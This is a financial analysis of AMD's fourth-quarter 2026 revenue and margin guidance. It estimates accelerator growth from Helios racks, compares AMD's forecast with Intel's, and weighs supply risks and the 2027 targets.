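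AMD's full-year outlook implies nearly the same figure. Su said Data Center revenue would more than double in 2026, according to the call transcript Eastmoney published. The segment's revenue was $16.6 billion in 2025, so it must exceed $33.2 billion in 2026. Revenue was $5.775 billion in the first quarter, $6.718 billion in the second and $8.546 billion in the third, or $21.04 billion in total. That leaves at least $12.2 billion for the fourth quarter.

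Hu gave a higher figure. 网易's *AMD电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the call, quotes her as saying Data Center would grow about 50% from the third quarter. That would take the segment to about $12.8 billion.

If total revenue is $17 billion, Hu's figure leaves about $4.2 billion for AMD's other businesses. That is $650 million, or 13%, less than their third-quarter revenue. AMD therefore seems to expect a substantial decline outside the data center.

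The size of the decline depends on how much Hu rounded. The other businesses would shrink by about $0.4 billion if she rounded from 47%, and by about $0.9 billion if she rounded from 53%.

Embedded is unlikely to be the cause, because its orders have been recovering. If Embedded revenue stays at $1.1 billion, Client and Gaming would have to fall from $3.7 billion to about $3.1 billion, some 22% below the fourth quarter of 2025. That drop would fit both the double-digit declines that Tom's Hardware mentions and AMD's plan to hold back PC chips while sales to end buyers are slow.

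Data Center growth of 50% would also be a sharp acceleration. The segment's quarter-over-quarter growth was about 7% in the first quarter of 2026, 16% in the second and 27% in the third. This trend makes further acceleration more plausible, but it doesn't explain the source of another $4.3 billion in quarterly revenue.

### How much comes from accelerators

Hu also said that the fourth quarter would be the first in which Data Center AI brought in more revenue than server processors. 网易 quotes her, Eastmoney lists the crossover as part of the fourth-quarter guidance, and *AMD的CPU时代，正在「落幕」*, a column on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, attributes the statement to both Su and Hu. All three describe the same call, and 网易 and Eastmoney used AI-assisted translations, so the exact wording is uncertain. But the claim is simple, so a translation error seems unlikely to have reversed it.

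If accelerators overtake servers only in the fourth quarter, they made up less than half of Data Center revenue in the third, or under $4.27 billion. In the fourth, they would make up more than half, or over $6.4 billion if the segment grows by 50%. Accelerator revenue would therefore have to rise by more than $2.1 billion.

Accelerators must supply more than half of the increase in Data Center revenue, whatever the segment's growth rate. If *D*₃ and *D*₄ are the segment's revenue in the third and fourth quarters, accelerator revenue starts below *D*₃/2 and ends above *D*₄/2, so it rises by more than (*D*₄ − *D*₃)/2.

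If the smaller businesses stay flat, Data Center revenue reaches $12.17 billion and accelerator sales exceed about $6.1 billion. Accelerator sales then rise by at least $1.8 billion, half of the company's total increase. If the smaller businesses shrink as Hu's figure implies, accelerators account for at least 59% of the increase, because Data Center also has to make up for lost PC and gaming sales.

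These limits are slightly imprecise because they divide all Data Center revenue between servers and accelerators, and the segment's networking and programmable chips could be counted in either part.

The actual contribution is almost certainly larger than the minimum. By the earlier estimate, server processors brought in at least $4.6 billion in the third quarter, which leaves no more than about $3.9 billion for accelerators. Accelerators would need another $2.5 billion just to match servers. Hu also spoke of a very significant step up in Data Center AI relative to servers, so she presumably expects more than a narrow lead.

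How far accelerator revenue exceeds server revenue depends on how fast server revenue grows. On the earlier estimates, server revenue rose by about 18% between the second and third quarters. The table assumes that it rises at the same rate again, that Data Center revenue grows by 50% and that Embedded revenue stays flat. Figures are in billions of dollars and do not all add up because of rounding.

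| | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center AI (estimate) | 3.9 | 7.4 | +3.4 |
| Server processors (estimate) | 4.6 | 5.4 | +0.8 |
| *Data Center together* | *8.5* | *12.8* | *+4.3* |
| Client and Gaming | 3.7 | 3.1 | −0.7 |
| Embedded | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Total | 13.4 | 17.0 | +3.6 |

AMD published a forecast only for the $17 billion total. The Data Center figure is calculated from the growth rate Hu gave, and the other fourth-quarter figures are estimates.

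Different assumptions about server growth change the split but not the main result. If server revenue did not grow, accelerator revenue would have to reach $8.2 billion. If server revenue grew by 39%, the two businesses would tie at $6.4 billion, which would contradict Hu. Server growth could exceed 18% because AMD is now shipping Venice as well as Turin, but a shortage of parts could keep it below that rate.

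Most of the accelerator growth has to come from the MI455X and the rest of the Helios rack. If sales of the MI350 Series and older GPUs stay near their second-quarter level of $2.8 billion, Helios must bring in about $4.6 billion, up from at most $1.1 billion in the third quarter. That increase of about $3.5 billion is nearly as large as the increase forecast for the whole company. Server growth would roughly offset the fall in PC and gaming sales, so AMD's forecast depends largely on how many Helios systems it can deliver by late December.

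### What the margin forecast implies

凤凰网 reports that AMD expects a non-GAAP gross margin of about 55%, one point less than in the third quarter, and non-GAAP operating expenses of about $3.75 billion. At the forecast's $17 billion midpoint, gross profit would be $9.35 billion, leaving operating income of about $5.6 billion after expenses, or 33% of revenue.

Operating income would be 43% higher than in the third quarter, on 27% more revenue. The lower gross margin would cost AMD about $170 million, but operating expenses would rise by only around 5%, so most of the added gross profit would become operating income. Across the forecast revenue range, operating income would be between about $5.3 billion and $5.9 billion.

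AMD did not forecast earnings per share. At its fixed 13% tax rate, $5.6 billion of operating income would give about $2.97 per share, up from $2.09, if the number of shares stays the same and interest income is similar.

The margin forecast also allows a rough estimate of the gross margin on accelerators. Gross profit would rise by about $1.86 billion on $3.62 billion of additional revenue, or 51 cents per dollar. Accelerators supply nearly all of the net increase in revenue, so their gross margin is probably near 50%. Rounding in AMD's two published margins could move this estimate by about four percentage points in either direction.

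A margin near 50% would still be healthy, and AMD makes more money in total by selling the racks than it would by forgoing them to protect its average margin. But accelerators will make up a still larger share of revenue in 2027, which would push the average down further unless server margins rise or Helios becomes cheaper to make. *AMD's data center surge shifts growth toward AI systems* (Hsiao, 2026) says AMD now has to generate more cash from its expansion without eroding its margins.

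Memory prices add to the pressure. According to 钛媒体, Hu said that AMD has signed long-term agreements with some suppliers and customers and is negotiating with customers to share the higher costs. Large customers may use their bargaining power to refuse most of the increase, but they are also competing for scarce chips, and getting their racks on time matters more to them than a few extra dollars per gigabyte.

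GAAP profit is harder to predict because of the customer warrants. 钛媒体 lists the third quarter's $1.097 billion revaluation as a loss, which is consistent with AMD's net income. If AMD's shares end December well above their price at the end of September, the company will probably record another loss on the warrants, unrelated to chip sales.

### The comparison with Intel

Intel forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion. The low end of AMD's forecast, $16.49 billion, is $490 million above the top of Intel's range. If both companies' revenue falls within their forecasts, AMD would outsell Intel for the first time.

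Journalists compared AMD's forecast with Intel's. Dina traces the comparison to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar attributes it to AMD in the headline *AMD says it will outsell Intel for the first time*, but AMD published only its own $17 billion forecast.

Intel's third-quarter revenue was $16.5 billion, $3.1 billion more than AMD's. At the midpoints of the two companies' forecasts, AMD would lead by $1.5 billion in the fourth quarter. AMD's expected growth accounts for $3.6 billion of that change and Intel's expected decline for about $1 billion. If Intel's revenue stayed flat instead, AMD would still lead by half a billion dollars at the midpoint of its forecast.

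AMD would pass Intel mainly because of its success in selling GPUs for AI. Without Data Center AI, AMD's forecast would be roughly $9.6 billion on the estimates above, far below Intel's. AMD would still trail Intel in processors, where the two have competed for decades. Intel sells most x86 processors and, unlike AMD, runs its own factories.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

Su said on the call that demand is higher than supply, according to 网易. If so, fourth-quarter revenue depends mostly on how much AMD and its partners can make and deliver. A little extra demand would not raise revenue much, and a modest fall might only reduce the order backlog.

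Wafer supply is probably a smaller risk to the fourth quarter than to 2027. An advanced chip usually spends three months or more in the factory before packaging and testing, so when AMD gave the forecast on November 3, factories must already have started most of the chips it will sell by December 26. AMD also held $11.5 billion of inventory when the quarter began. It therefore had a good idea of how many finished chips it would have.

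Advanced packaging can cause later delays. Each MI455X combines several pieces of silicon with twelve stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a fault in assembly can waste all of them. If a packaging line produced fewer good units than planned, AMD's sales would fall within weeks.

If AMD collected the full reported price of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack, it would have to supply roughly 840 to 920 Helios racks to earn $4.6 billion in revenue. Each rack uses 864 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so AMD would need more than 700,000 stacks in total. The actual number could be higher, because AMD probably earns less than the full price and would have to supply more racks for the same revenue.

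Su said that AMD had obtained more supply since August, which is one of her reasons for raising the 2027 targets, but she did not say how much more. By her own account, AMD, like Intel, can't meet all of its demand, though it appears to have secured enough parts for the growth it has promised. Wheatley's report that Su saw no supply problem like Intel's at AMD therefore slightly overstates the difference between the two companies.

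### Building and installing the racks

Rack production seems the most likely cause of any fourth-quarter shortfall. The MI455X brought in at most $1.1 billion in the third quarter, or about 220 racks at the lower reported price. To meet the forecast, AMD's suppliers and partners would need to produce about four times as much in the fourth quarter. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro are only beginning to ship their systems, and new production lines tend to have problems that don't appear in small batches.

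When AMD sells chips to a partner that builds the rack, it can record the revenue before the rack is finished. This gives AMD some protection from delays late in the process, but a partner that runs out of switch trays or cooling parts will not keep accepting GPUs for long.

Revenue of $4.6 billion over thirteen weeks is about $350 million a week, so a ten-day delay in shipments would reduce AMD's revenue for the quarter by about $510 million. That would put AMD at the bottom of its forecast range if everything else went to plan. Shipments usually increase toward the end of a period of rapid growth, so a shorter delay in December could have the same effect. A delay of about three weeks would bring AMD's revenue down to the top of Intel's range.

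If racks ship late, most of their revenue would move into the first quarter of 2027. Missing the forecast for this reason would hurt AMD's share price and its reputation for execution, but a canceled order would be much more serious. To tell a delay from a cancellation, investors would need to know what happened to inventory and whether AMD kept its 2027 targets.

Customers also need buildings with enough power and liquid cooling. At the rack's maximum draw of 245 kilowatts, 900 racks would use about 220 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Five large customers can plausibly find that much power between them. Finding enough becomes far harder in 2027, when planned AMD deployments total roughly 3 gigawatts.

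The analyst who raised that figure on the call also asked about financing. In the reply Kovar quotes, Su discussed land, power and other data center infrastructure but not financing. Financing matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on outside investors. Wheatley reports that Anthropic published its prospectus for a stock market listing in the week before AMD's results. If investors became less willing to fund AI companies, AMD's 2027 orders would be at greater risk than its fourth-quarter shipments, many of which are going into sites that customers have already prepared.

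### AMD's targets for 2027

AMD expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027. That is more than twice the rate in the long-term financial model it presented in November 2025, 网易 reports. It also expects server revenue to about double; in August it forecast growth of more than 70%. Data Center AI should grow faster than AMD predicted in August, and the Data Center segment should supply more than 80% of the company's revenue.

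If AMD meets its fourth-quarter forecast, its 2026 revenue will be about $52.2 billion. Growth of 80% in 2027 would raise that to about $94 billion, or an average of $23.5 billion a quarter. Four quarters at $17 billion would total only $68 billion, so AMD would have to keep growing after December to reach $94 billion. Growth of about 13% every quarter would be enough and would bring quarterly revenue to about $28 billion by the end of 2027.

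That is much slower than the 27% growth AMD forecasts for the fourth quarter, but AMD would have to sustain it for a year, adding between $2.3 billion and $3.3 billion of revenue every quarter. AMD had not come close to that before the third quarter of 2026.

The targets also imply that accelerator revenue will grow to about 2.4 times its 2026 level in 2027, or somewhere around $40 billion. Data Center would need at least $75 billion that year, about 2.2 times its expected 2026 revenue of $33.9 billion, and server revenue is only expected to double. The accelerator multiple hardly changes with how 2026 revenue is split between servers and accelerators, so it is more reliable than most estimates of AMD's accelerator business. Dina quotes Su as saying that the data center CPU business "will about double", and 钛媒体 reports that AMD expects Data Center AI to more than double.

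The planned 3 gigawatts of racks would be enough for this if they arrived on time. At the rack's maximum power draw and reported price, they would be worth roughly $61 billion to $67 billion, well above the $40 billion AMD needs. That range overstates AMD's revenue, because cooling uses some of the power and partners keep some of the money. AMD could probably still reach its target if a fair part of the capacity slipped into 2028.

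AMD's other businesses would bring in about $18 billion in 2026 on the estimates above. If they shrank by 10% in 2027, AMD would lose $1.8 billion in revenue, about 2% of its target for the year. A weak PC market is therefore a bigger problem for the PC business than for AMD's overall growth.

Profit should grow faster than revenue if AMD keeps to its plan. Hu said that operating expenses would grow less than half as fast as revenue, or less than about 40%. If gross margin stays at 55%, operating income would exceed $32 billion, or about 34% of revenue. That is only slightly more than the 33% implied for the fourth quarter of 2026, so most of the improvement in operating margin would come from AMD holding its fourth-quarter level for a full year. Each point of gross margin would be worth about $940 million, so profit would depend a lot on sharing the cost of memory.

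The main risk 钛媒体 adds is that large customers are designing their own accelerators. OpenAI and Meta buy Helios, but they are also developing chips that could replace some of AMD's. This is unlikely to affect the fourth quarter, since customers do not abandon racks they are about to install. It could limit repeat orders in late 2027, especially if the new chips are cheaper for the models these companies run most often. Sales of host processors for those chips would offset only part of the loss.

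A full-year target is also less certain than a quarterly forecast. AMD has most of the fourth quarter's chips in hand or in production, but much of its 2027 revenue depends on factories, data centers and funding that do not yet exist. Su's "visibility" presumably means detailed plans with customers, some of them under contract. She has already raised the server target once, which is a good sign, but chip demand forecasts tend to look best when parts are scarce, because customers order early and sometimes more than they need.

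### How investors reacted

Wheatley reports that AMD's shares rose more than 5% in late trading on November 3, after the results. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, puts the gain at about 8%. The two figures probably come from different times that evening. Fewer people trade after hours, so prices can move quickly and do not always last into the next day.

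The gain came even though chip stocks had been falling for a week and Intel's shares had dropped sharply after its own forecast. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Bloomberg that the results would encourage investors, who had begun to look more critically at AI spending and its returns, according to 网易.

The shares probably rose on more than the third-quarter figures. The fourth-quarter forecast was a larger surprise, and the new 2027 target gave investors a reason to raise their estimates for a whole year. That also makes the shares more sensitive to bad news about Helios. As 钛媒体 argues, the market has already priced in much of the good news, so disappointing deliveries could push the shares down again.

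AMD also announced two investor conferences for the rest of the quarter, one on December 1 and a Barclays technology conference on December 9. By December 9, fewer than three weeks of the quarter will remain, and AMD should know fairly well whether Helios shipments are on schedule. AMD won't report each business's actual revenue until its full results in early 2027.
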